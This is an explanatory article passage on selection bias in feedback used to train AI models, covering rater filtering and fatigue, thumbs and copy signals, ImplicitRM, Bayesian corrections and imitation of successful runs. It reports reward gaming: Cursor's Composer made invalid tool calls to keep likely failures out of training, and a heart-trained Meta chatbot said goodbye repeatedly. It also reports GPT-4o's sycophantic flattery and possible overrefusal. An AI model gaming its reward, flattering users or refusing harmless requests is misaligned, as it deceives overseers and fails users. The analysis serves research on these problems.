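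These figures come from a data set about AI harms. To build it, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, keeping only the theme labels on which three language models agreed. For every theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

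inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

The random sets contain as many scores as the theme. A value near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers averaged each rater's values and split the raters at the median. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority judgement, with a score of 50 as the cutoff for harm.

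The headline figures overstate this filter's effect. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, with the more consistent half giving higher ratings. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Using only the more consistent half flipped the full pool's majority judgement on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of that figure and the 7.3% (11 prompts) that flipped when the researchers used only the less consistent half.

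Chance may explain some of these changes, since groups of five raters vary and the paper does not compare its results with random halves of the pool. The choice of prompts also made changes more likely. Li and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

### Noise or judgement

The filter may be removing noise. In PRISM, another data set that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. A few careless people cannot explain the inconsistency, because the median PRISM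 rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the similar pairs they rated.

But the filter may also remove people whose answers vary for a reason. Suppose two people rate five prompts about self-harm and five harmless prompts on other subjects. Three of the self-harm prompts are questions about avoiding risks, and two are requests for dangerous instructions.

| | Three questions about avoiding risks | Two dangerous requests | Five harmless prompts | Inconsistency for self-harm | Average rating |
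|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Second rater | 10 | 90 | 10 | About 1.7 | 26 |

Both raters follow a clear rule, but the second scores as highly inconsistent on the measure because they distinguish between prompts on the same theme. The first rater is also stricter, so the measure itself could produce a link between consistency and high harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a link, a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating, and interpreted it as a sign that inconsistent raters are too permissive.

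The best evidence of noise comes from identical or nearly identical items, but the filter compares prompts that may share only a theme. That evidence therefore gives less support to this filter than to removing raters who contradict themselves on repeated items, since careless raters often do this and people with unusual but settled opinions do not.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking each rater's consistency by repeating 5% to 8% of their items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds 5% to the cost. Unlike a test of agreement with researchers, this check does not penalize raters merely for holding minority views. But it would not reveal that a rater consistently interprets a word like "helpful" differently from the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by their consistency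 improves reward models.

### Raters who leave or grow tired

The pool keeps changing after hiring. Suppose half of the raters find disturbing material very upsetting, and 15% of them quit each month, compared with 5% of the others. If the developer does not replace anyone, the more easily upset raters fall from 50% of the pool to 21% after a year. This matters for the reward model if the raters who left would have judged responses differently from those who stayed.

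Vendors can produce a similar effect by routing tasks. If a vendor sends prompts about abuse only to raters who have agreed to see disturbing material, the data contain no judgements of those prompts from the other raters. Overlap then fails for those raters, even though they are still in the pool.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites public evidence of strain among people who do this kind of work. The reported conditions include repeated exposure to violent and abusive material, high workloads, insecure contracts and little mental health support. Most of the evidence concerns content moderation and safety labeling, with much less on people who compare model responses. Strain is a plausible reason to quit, but it is hard to predict how departures would change the labels. People who tolerate disturbing material might be less likely to call it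 harmful, but Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on raters who stay. They suggest that long periods of stressful work could change what raters prefer, for example by making them favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The data would then record the judgements of tired or distressed people rather than the judgements the same people would make when rested. Their paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not measure any such effect.

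Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that a fraction f of judgements comes from raters in a changed state, which raises their probability of preferring response A by δ. The overall probability of preferring A then rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, values chosen for illustration, an evenly split comparison becomes 53% to 47%, and the learned score difference rises from 0 to 0.12. Under the formula for the best policy given earlier, this multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.12 ÷ β), so the odds rise by 13% when β is 1 and more than triple when β is 0.1.

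Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and it might not make the estimate much more precise, because raters with the same employer, schedule and material may change in similar ways. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

With dated labels linked to individual raters, a developer could check whether preferences change during a work session or after a run of disturbing prompts. The hypothesis that fatigue or distress changes raters' preferences would look weaker if those preferences stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions. Only a change within one rater's record would suggest fatigue or distress, because the pool's overall preferences can also drift when raters leave, even if nobody changes their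 mind.

Outside researchers rarely have such data, so the proposed pilot study would examine model responses instead. It would give 200 prompts, some about grief, abuse or loneliness, to three versions of the Tulu 3 model from successive stages of training. The study would test whether the proposed measures of emotional style work, but it could not show that the raters' condition caused any differences between the versions.

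### Raters' backgrounds and reward models

Li and colleagues measured how much raters' traits explain their harm ratings. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ratings. Traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Changing the mix of raters would therefore alter average ratings only modestly, though it could matter more for borderline prompts. Safety models adapted to individual raters were significantly better at predicting those raters' ratings, which suggests that a single model for everyone misses real differences.

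Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same traits did not usefully predict which raters were inconsistent, so their filter would probably not remove a particular demographic group. It would, however, remove many lenient raters.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested whether reward models depended on who supplied the labels. It divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the held-out raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. The small gap suggests that reward models can generalize across the people in a pool. But all the raters had passed the screening, so the test cannot show how well the models predict the preferences of people the screening rejected.

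Evidence about finished language models is harder to interpret. Chalkidis cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback tended to reflect the views of liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. Models without that training were closer to people with moderate views and lower incomes. This suggests that the later stages of training caused the difference, but not how much was due to the raters' own opinions and how much to screening, instructions or the choice of prompts.

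Earlier rater pools may still influence preference data when a model is the judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a model that labels comparisons can pass its learned preferences to the next model. For example, GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3. If the people whose ratings trained a judge were an unusual group, a new model could inherit some of their preferences even if none of them rated its responses.

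## Feedback from the users who choose to give it

Hired raters judge the responses a developer shows them, but users of a deployed chatbot choose whether to give feedback. Explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, shows whether the user approved, but only for the few responses that someone rated. Implicit feedback comes from ordinary use, such as copying an answer, sharing it or opening a link in it. It provides positive examples but no certain negative ones, because a user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it or may have been satisfied just reading it.

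*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) compares thumb ratings with clicks in Asta, a pair of AI tools for searching and summarizing scientific papers. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to fewer than 2% of reports, but clicked on links in at least 15% of the search tool's reports. Clicks provide some information about quality. In the summarizing tool, the click rate was 5.5% for reports that a language model judged good and 3.8% for those it judged poor. But clicks also depend on the interface. As people gained experience, they clicked less in the search tool, probably because they could read its results without opening anything.

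### Which responses get a thumb

About 48% of the ratings that users gave BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022, were thumbs up. This figure covers only the messages that users rated, so it doesn't show how satisfied users were overall.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) also paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of BlenderBot's messages, which allows a rare check on the users' feedback. Three crowdworkers judged each message by majority vote. The table combines their results, weighting each reason for a thumbs-down by how often users gave it.

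| BlenderBot messages | Number | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 90% |
| Thumbs-down | 55,798 | 49% |
| All rated messages | 107,136 | 68% |
| Unrated messages | 2,637,942 | 82% |

Users gave a thumbs-up to 48% of the messages they rated, while crowdworkers approved of 82% of the unrated ones. Selection explains about 14 points of this 34-point gap, since crowdworkers approved of only 68% of the rated messages. The other 20 points come from disagreement between users and crowdworkers about the rated messages. Users may have been careless or hostile, or they may have known better than an outsider what they wanted. If the crowdworkers were right, a bad message had about a 7% chance of being rated, and a good one about 3%.

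Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may miss some of the worst responses. In user tests reported in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), people readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. But when the scenario involved a more serious problem, such as a potentially harmful answer, some people at first looked for another way to report it. Several assumed that the thumbs were only for voting.

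Trends in ratings are also hard to interpret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025 for "disempowerment potential", a risk that the conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. This risk became more common over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether conversations had changed or different people had started giving ratings. For example, if better models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about mistakes become rarer and every other kind of conversation makes up a larger share of the data.

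### Two explanations for one copy rate

Suppose users copy 20% of a chatbot's answers. A copy requires that the user is satisfied and also that the user is inclined to copy a satisfying answer. If these are independent for answers of the same kind,

copy rate = share satisfied × share inclined to copy

A 20% copy rate is equally consistent with either 80% satisfaction and 25% of users inclined to copy, or 25% satisfaction and 80% inclined to copy. Satisfaction could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and more data would only make the estimate of the copy rate more precise.

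The simplest approach is to label every uncopied answer as bad, just as untested patients are labeled healthy in sepsis models. The reward model then learns the probability that a user is satisfied multiplied by the probability that a satisfied user copies the answer. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with both factual answers and casual conversation, but half of satisfied users copy factual answers and only 5% copy conversation. The copy rates are 40% and 4%, so factual answers look ten times as good.

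Policy training mainly compares responses to the same prompt, so differences in how often users copy or click across types of prompt do limited damage. They weaken the signal for conversational prompts but don't reverse it. Differences in copying or clicking between responses to the same prompt are more dangerous. For example, a block of code is easier to copy than a correct warning not to run any code, even if users are equally glad to have either.

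Meta ran into this problem with the heart reactions that users can leave on its chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict which messages would get a heart, with all other messages coded as zero. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. Hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart.

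The researchers then trained language models on this reward, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without that reward. But the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. The reward model also penalized some valid refusals, since users seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing such examples with a simple safety filter helped only slightly.

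The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. Hearts were also somewhat related to satisfaction, since new users who gave more of them were more likely to return the following week. But a farewell can get a heart without being a better answer.

A model can learn to keep its own failures out of the data. The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls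 as failures.

### ImplicitRM

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for separating users' satisfaction from their inclination to give feedback. It divides responses into four groups by whether the user was satisfied and whether they were "active", meaning inclined to copy a satisfying response. The table shows how 100 responses would divide under the two explanations of a 20% copy rate.

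| Group | Copied? | 80% satisfied, 25% active | 25% satisfied, 80% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and active | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Dissatisfied and active | No | 5 | 60 |
| Satisfied and passive | No | 60 | 5 |
| Dissatisfied and passive | No | 15 | 15 |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a fixed language model. One estimates s, the probability that a user is satisfied with a response, and the other estimates a, the probability that the user is active. The method gives each response a weight w, the estimated probability of satisfaction once it is known whether the user copied the response. For a copied response, w is 1. For an uncopied one, leaving out a small constant that stabilizes the calculation,

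w = s(1 − a) ÷ (1 − sa)

The satisfaction network then minimizes the average over all responses of

−[w × log s + (1 − w) × log(1 − s)]

The activity network has a matching loss. Training alternates between recalculating the weights and updating both networks.

The paper proves that the satisfaction loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would calculate from users' true satisfaction. But the group probabilities depend on s and a, and a developer cannot calculate their individual values from the copy rate.

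If the networks start with s = 0.8 and a = 0.25, each uncopied response has a weight of 0.75. The 20 copied responses and 0.75 × 80 of the others imply 80 satisfied users, which matches the starting estimate. If they start with s = 0.25 and a = 0.8, the weight is 0.0625 and the total is 25, which also matches the starting estimate. Swapping the two networks leaves the method's equations unchanged, so the equations can't determine which network represents satisfaction. A developer would need outside information to tell them apart, such as a feature known to affect copying but not satisfaction.

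Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on feedback simulated from three data sets with known ratings: helpfulness in HelpSteer, GPT-4's overall scores in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each set of ratings at the median into satisfied and dissatisfied, hid some of the positive labels, and treated everything without a visible positive label as uncopied. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

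| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training (uncopied means bad) | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best other method tested | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

On HelpSteer, inverse propensity weighting did worse than no correction. The method requires a record of which cases were selected. A lender knows which applicants it rejected, but a log of copies doesn't show whether a user who copied nothing was dissatisfied or just passive. The version tested still treated uncopied responses as bad, so it reweighted labels that were often wrong.

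The method's proof assumes that activity is unrelated to satisfaction among users who see the same response, but in the simulator, satisfied users are always active at first and dissatisfied users are active half the time. This mismatch matters little because dissatisfied users never copy anything.

A more serious problem is that, as the paper describes the procedure, the researchers then hid positive labels at random, so every satisfied user's label had the same chance of staying visible, whatever the prompt. The test therefore omits the paper's own motivating example, in which people copy factual answers more readily than conversation. Standard methods for learning from positive and unlabeled data assume this constant chance, and the best of them came within about 0.05 of ImplicitRM on each data set.

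A constant chance also makes naive training look worse than it is. If half of the positive labels are hidden, a naive model estimates 40% when the true value is 80%, and 30% when it is 60%. These low estimates greatly reduce R², even though the model ranks the responses correctly. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over naive training was about 0.65 when 10% of positive labels were visible, but 0.10 when 90% were.

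The researchers also used reward models from the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment to train two language models for 20 steps. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, classified their answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe.

| Language model and test | Naive reward model | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 83.8% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, StrongReject | 90.1% | 97.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 88.3% |
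| Qwen3 4B, HarmBench | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, StrongReject | 92.2% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, WildGuardMix | 80.9% | 89.7% |

ImplicitRM also beat the other three methods tested this way, by smaller margins. The paper gives no scores for the language models before this training, so it is unclear whether the naive reward model made them safer or less safe. The scoring rewards refusals, and the paper does not report whether the models began refusing harmless requests.

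### Estimating quality from thumbs

With thumbs, a developer knows which users responded and what they thought. That still isn't enough to determine average satisfaction. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks. If everyone who clicks does so honestly,

thumbs-up per conversation = q × r₊

thumbs-down per conversation = (1 − q) × r₋

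There are two equations and three unknowns. Dividing one by the other gives

q ÷ (1 − q) = (thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down) × (r₋ ÷ r₊)

Suppose 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. The satisfaction rate is 50% if dissatisfied users are twice as likely to click as satisfied ones, and 80% if they are eight times as likely.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) address this with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the unknowns. They took 20,000 UltraFeedback responses, grouped the prompts by topic, and dropped about half of the responses because their prompts fit no clear topic. They counted a response as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, so the true share of good responses was 62.5%.

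They then simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Within each topic, satisfied users had between a 2% and a 12% chance of clicking. Dissatisfied users had that chance multiplied by a random factor between 1 and some maximum. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true quality, in percentage points.

| Maximum factor | Naive average | Inverse propensity weighting | Bayesian model, weak priors | Same model, informed priors |
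|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

The naive error is 25 to 43 points in the paper's abstract, but as low as 2.5 points in its detailed results. With a maximum factor of 10, four Bayesian models without informed priors were off by 22 to 33 points. The weighting corrected for some topics getting more feedback than others, but not for dissatisfied users clicking more within a topic.

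The informed model uses two loose prior beliefs, that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click. Morandi and Viswanathan stress that neither is a belief about quality. But once the thumbs are counted, any belief about relative click rates implies a belief about quality through the equation above. If the belief about click rates is wrong, the counts can't correct it, because every value of r₋ ÷ r₊ has a value of q that fits them.

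The priors were also close to the truth in this test. The simulated click rate for satisfied users averaged 7%, exactly the prior's center. The typical factor for dissatisfied users was about 1.7 when the maximum was 3 and 3.2 when it was 10, and the prior's assumed 2.5 fell between them. The informed model did best in those two cases. In 50 repeated simulations with a maximum of 10, its 95% interval always contained the true quality but was typically 40 points wide. A simpler model that assumed equal click rates within each topic gave intervals about 6 points wide, none of which contained the true value.

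A developer with real users would need a source for these priors. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest centering the prior for r₋ ÷ r₊ on the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up, a shortcut that assumes quality is about 50%. Putting this ratio into the equation gives q ÷ (1 − q) = 1, so the central estimate of quality is 50% whatever the true value. They argue that the priors are wide enough to allow for the error if quality is between 30% and 70%, but that range is itself an assumption about the quality being estimated.

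Even with the correct ratio, the equation may misestimate quality for real users. In the BlenderBot data, bad messages were about 2.1 times as likely as good ones to get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With that ratio, the equation estimates that 66% of messages were good, but crowdworkers judged about 82% to be good. The remaining gap comes from disagreement between users and crowdworkers, which the simulation leaves out because it assumes that every thumb matches the true label.

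### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term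 feedback.

Neither account covers who rates responses, how often they do so, or how OpenAI treated conversations without a rating. The accounts are evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but not that selection was the cause. Users in general may like flattery in the moment, in which case ratings from every user would have produced the same reward.

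Selection alone could still have had this effect. Suppose flattering and plain responses each satisfy 80% of users. Satisfied users give a thumbs-up to 4% of flattering responses but 2% of plain ones, and dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down to 4% of either kind. For every 1,000 responses of each kind, the flattering ones get 32 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, or 80% positive. The plain ones get 16 and 8, or 67%. A model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter, even though users are equally satisfied with both.

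OpenAI's tests before the release do not show which explanation is right. OpenAI released the update because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. In such tests, OpenAI usually measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. Favorable thumbs ratings could reflect the same selection as the training data, whereas usage patterns also cover people who never click a thumb. OpenAI does not say which measures looked good.

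The Claude ratings leave the same question open. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, but they could not observe how the same users would have rated a different response, or what users who gave no rating thought. Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. This fits OpenAI's point about short-term feedback. If people regret a response only later, ratings given at the time would not reflect that regret, even if every user gave one.

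## What a model learns by imitating only successful runs

When a program can check the result of a task, a developer can label every attempt as a success or a failure without waiting for users to click a button. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the developer then discards the failures and trains the model on the successes. This often works in practice, although Wald's planes suggest that it should mislead, since records of survivors alone don't show which choices led to survival. A short calculation explains why it works.

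*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) uses the name success conditioning for the general method of collecting runs, selecting those that reached a desired outcome, and training a policy to act as the old policy did in those runs. Developers use it for reasoning models, models that call software tools, and robots. Decision Transformers, which are closely related, learn to predict the actions in past runs given the total reward (the return) that each run went on to receive. An operator then asks for actions that go with a high return.

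### The success-conditioned policy

Let s be the state, meaning the situation the policy faces, and let π₀(a | s) be the old policy's probability of taking action a there. Q(s, a) is the chance that a run succeeds if the policy takes action a and then carries on as before. V(s) is the average of Q over the old policy's choices, so it is the overall chance of success from s. By Bayes' rule, the share of successful runs in which the policy took action a at s is

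π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) ÷ V(s)

Imitating only successful runs multiplies each action's old probability by its success rate divided by the average success rate. Wald used the same rule in reverse to work out survival rates from the hits on returning planes.

Suppose a coding agent patches a bug immediately in 90% of its runs and reproduces the bug first in the other 10%. Immediate patches work half the time, and reproducing the bug first always works. Of every 100 runs, 55 succeed, 45 with an immediate patch and 10 by reproducing the bug first. A model that imitates those 55 runs will reproduce the bug first 18% of the time instead of 10%, and its success rate will rise from 55% to 59%. An analyst who saw only the same 55 runs might wrongly conclude that immediate patching works better, since 82% of them used it. To compare the methods, the analyst would need to know how common each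 was among all the attempts. Imitation doesn't require that information, because the mix of successful runs already reflects how often the old policy used each method.

### How much one round gains

The gain from imitating only successful runs can be tiny. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The old policy picks each option half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. After one round of exact imitation, the policy picks the options with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, respectively. This raises its success rate to 0.50005, closing 1% of the gap to the best policy. An analyst with enough data on both successes and failures could switch to the better option at once.

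Further rounds improve the policy slowly. Each round multiplies the odds in favor of the better option by 0.505 ÷ 0.495, or about 1.02, so it takes 110 rounds for the policy to choose that option 90% of the time. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) study the same update with positive rewards of any size instead of success and failure. They prove that repeated rounds converge to the best policy if every round is exact, which requires unlimited data and a policy that can represent any set of probabilities.

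Rare good actions also gain little probability in each round. Since no success rate exceeds 1, a single round can multiply an action's probability by at most 1 ÷ V(s). If an action always succeeds, the others succeed half the time, and the old policy takes the good one in 1 of every 1,000 runs, one round raises its probability to about 0.2%. It takes ten rounds to reach 50%. With real samples, the action may disappear first. At its starting probability, it has a 61% chance of never occurring in 500 runs. An action with zero probability stays at zero under the formula.

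One round can help much more when the average success rate is low. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, describe a case in which a good action is rare and the usual action nearly always fails. For example, the policy might take the good action 1% of the time, where the good action succeeds 99% of the time and the usual action succeeds 1% of the time. Each action then produces half of the successes, so one round of imitating them raises the success rate from 2% to 50%, still far from the 99% that the best policy would achieve.

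### Russo's theorem

Russo proves that success conditioning solves a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods use the old policy's runs to estimate how much a change would help, and limit the size of the change because the estimate becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its data. The success-conditioned policy is the policy π that maximizes

Σ d(s) × A(s, π)

subject to the limit

Σ d⁺(s) × χ²(π, π₀; s) ≤ Σ d⁺(s) × I(s)

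Both sums run over states. The other terms are:

- d(s) is the average number of visits to s in one of the old policy's runs, and d⁺(s) is the same average for successful runs only.
- A(s, π) is the advantage: how much the chance of success at s rises if π picks the next action and the old policy does the rest.
- χ²(π, π₀; s) is the chi-squared divergence, the sum over actions of (π − π₀)² ÷ π₀. It is large when π often takes actions that the old policy rarely took.
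- I(s) is the action-influence. It is the variance of Q across the old policy's actions, divided by V(s)².

When a model imitates only successful runs, the old policy's runs determine the limit on how far the policy can move, whereas in other trust-region methods an engineer usually chooses that limit. If the choice of action made little difference to success, the limit is tight and the policy barely moves.

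The theorem comes with an identity that holds at every state:

A(s, π₊) ÷ V(s) = χ²(π₊, π₀; s) = I(s)

The relative improvement, the size of the policy change and the action-influence are all the same number, which is 0.0001 in the bandit and 0.074 in the bug-fixing example. The relative improvement equals the action-influence because the new policy's chance of success at s is the average of Q², divided by V(s). This exceeds V(s) by the variance of Q divided by V(s). A variance is never negative, so the new policy's choice at s is at least as good on average as the old one's.

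A(s, π₊) assumes that the old policy takes over after one step. If the new policy also makes the later choices, each of those is at least as good on average as the old policy's choice would be. Exact imitation of true successes therefore cannot lower the success rate of whole runs, though it may change almost nothing.

Real training is never exact, but an inequality that *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses to analyze this kind of training leads to a more practical guarantee:

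new success rate ≥ old success rate × (1 + fall in imitation loss)

The imitation loss is the negative log of the probability that a model gives to all of a run's actions, averaged over the old policy's successful runs. If the loss falls by 0.1 and the old success rate was 50%, the new success rate is at least 55%. This guarantee requires the loss to fall on new successful runs too, so it doesn't apply to a model that merely memorizes its training examples.

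Developers can also use the identity as a diagnostic. They can calculate the policy change by comparing the two models' probabilities along successful runs they already have, without collecting or grading new ones. Russo notes that nobody yet knows how well this works in large-scale training.

The chi-squared limit restricts increases in rare actions more tightly than the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the old policy takes an action with probability δ, a fixed chi-squared limit lets that probability rise to roughly √δ, while a fixed KL limit lets it rise to roughly 1 ÷ log(1/δ). For a one-in-a-million action, that is about 0.1% under the chi-squared limit and 7% under the KL limit, ignoring constants that depend on the limit.

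### The link to REINFORCE

REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes sampled actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed runs have no effect and the algorithm imitates the successes. Russo shows that the first small step of success conditioning points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step. If developers collect new runs after every step, they are doing REINFORCE, but if they take many steps on the same runs, the model moves toward π₊. Reusing runs saves money because generating and grading them often costs far more than extra training.

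Discarding failures also makes training on old runs more stable. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), lowering the probability of failed runs can make a model break down completely, whereas an objective built only from successes has an upper limit.

When a model trains on more than one task, the objective depends on the averaging method. Let p be the chance that the model solves a given task. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that REINFORCE maximizes the average of p. Sampling attempts at each task until a fixed number succeed, and imitating those, maximizes the average of log p. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, approximately maximizes the average of the arcsine of √p.

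The logarithm gives more weight to hard tasks, so a task that the model solves 1% of the time gets 50 times the weight of one it solves half the time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a developer who makes a fixed number of attempts per task can approximate this objective by dividing each task's update by its number of successes instead of its number of attempts. With 16 attempts per task, the ratio of weights is about 7 instead of 50, because the harder task often has no successes. This method beat GRPO on all the models and tasks in the paper. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one objective over another, since a flexible enough model would solve every task under any of them.

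### When success depends on luck

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about imitating runs with good outcomes. In their gambling task, an agent chooses once among three actions. The safe action always earns 1. One gamble earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The other gamble also loses on average and never earns exactly 1. The training data come from an agent that picks at random.

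If a model imitates only the runs that earned 1, two thirds of its examples show the safe action and one third show the first gamble. Its expected return is 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17, while always choosing the safe action would earn 1. More data filtered the same way would not help, because the gamble wins in every run that passes the filter, even though its average return is −2.5.

Paster and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this problem. A model trained to reach a goal by imitating the runs that reached it will reach the goal every time if and only if, in the training data,

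P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal reached)

where the history includes the latest action. In other words, knowing that a run reached its goal must not help anyone predict what the environment did along the way. The gamble violates this condition, since knowing that the run earned 1 reveals that the bet paid off. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, found by constructing a counterexample. The corrected theorem applies to policies that remember the whole run.

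Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, has three steps:

1. A neural network sorts the runs into clusters. Training rewards it for clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes it for clusters that help predict the environment's responses.
2. A second model estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. The policy learns to choose actions given the current state and the cluster's average return, instead of the return that a particular run happened to earn.

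In the gambling task, a cluster could contain all the runs that took the same action. The lucky and unlucky gambles are then both assigned their average return of −2.5, and a model asked for a return of 1 takes the safe action. ESPER needs the unlucky runs to calculate these averages, so a developer who has deleted the failures cannot use it.

The researchers compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. In one test, the opponent at Connect Four overlooked the rightmost column 20% of the time, and half of the training games came from a player who relied on this mistake by stacking pieces there. In another, the agent had to build a tile worth 128 in the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The table shows each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.

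| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

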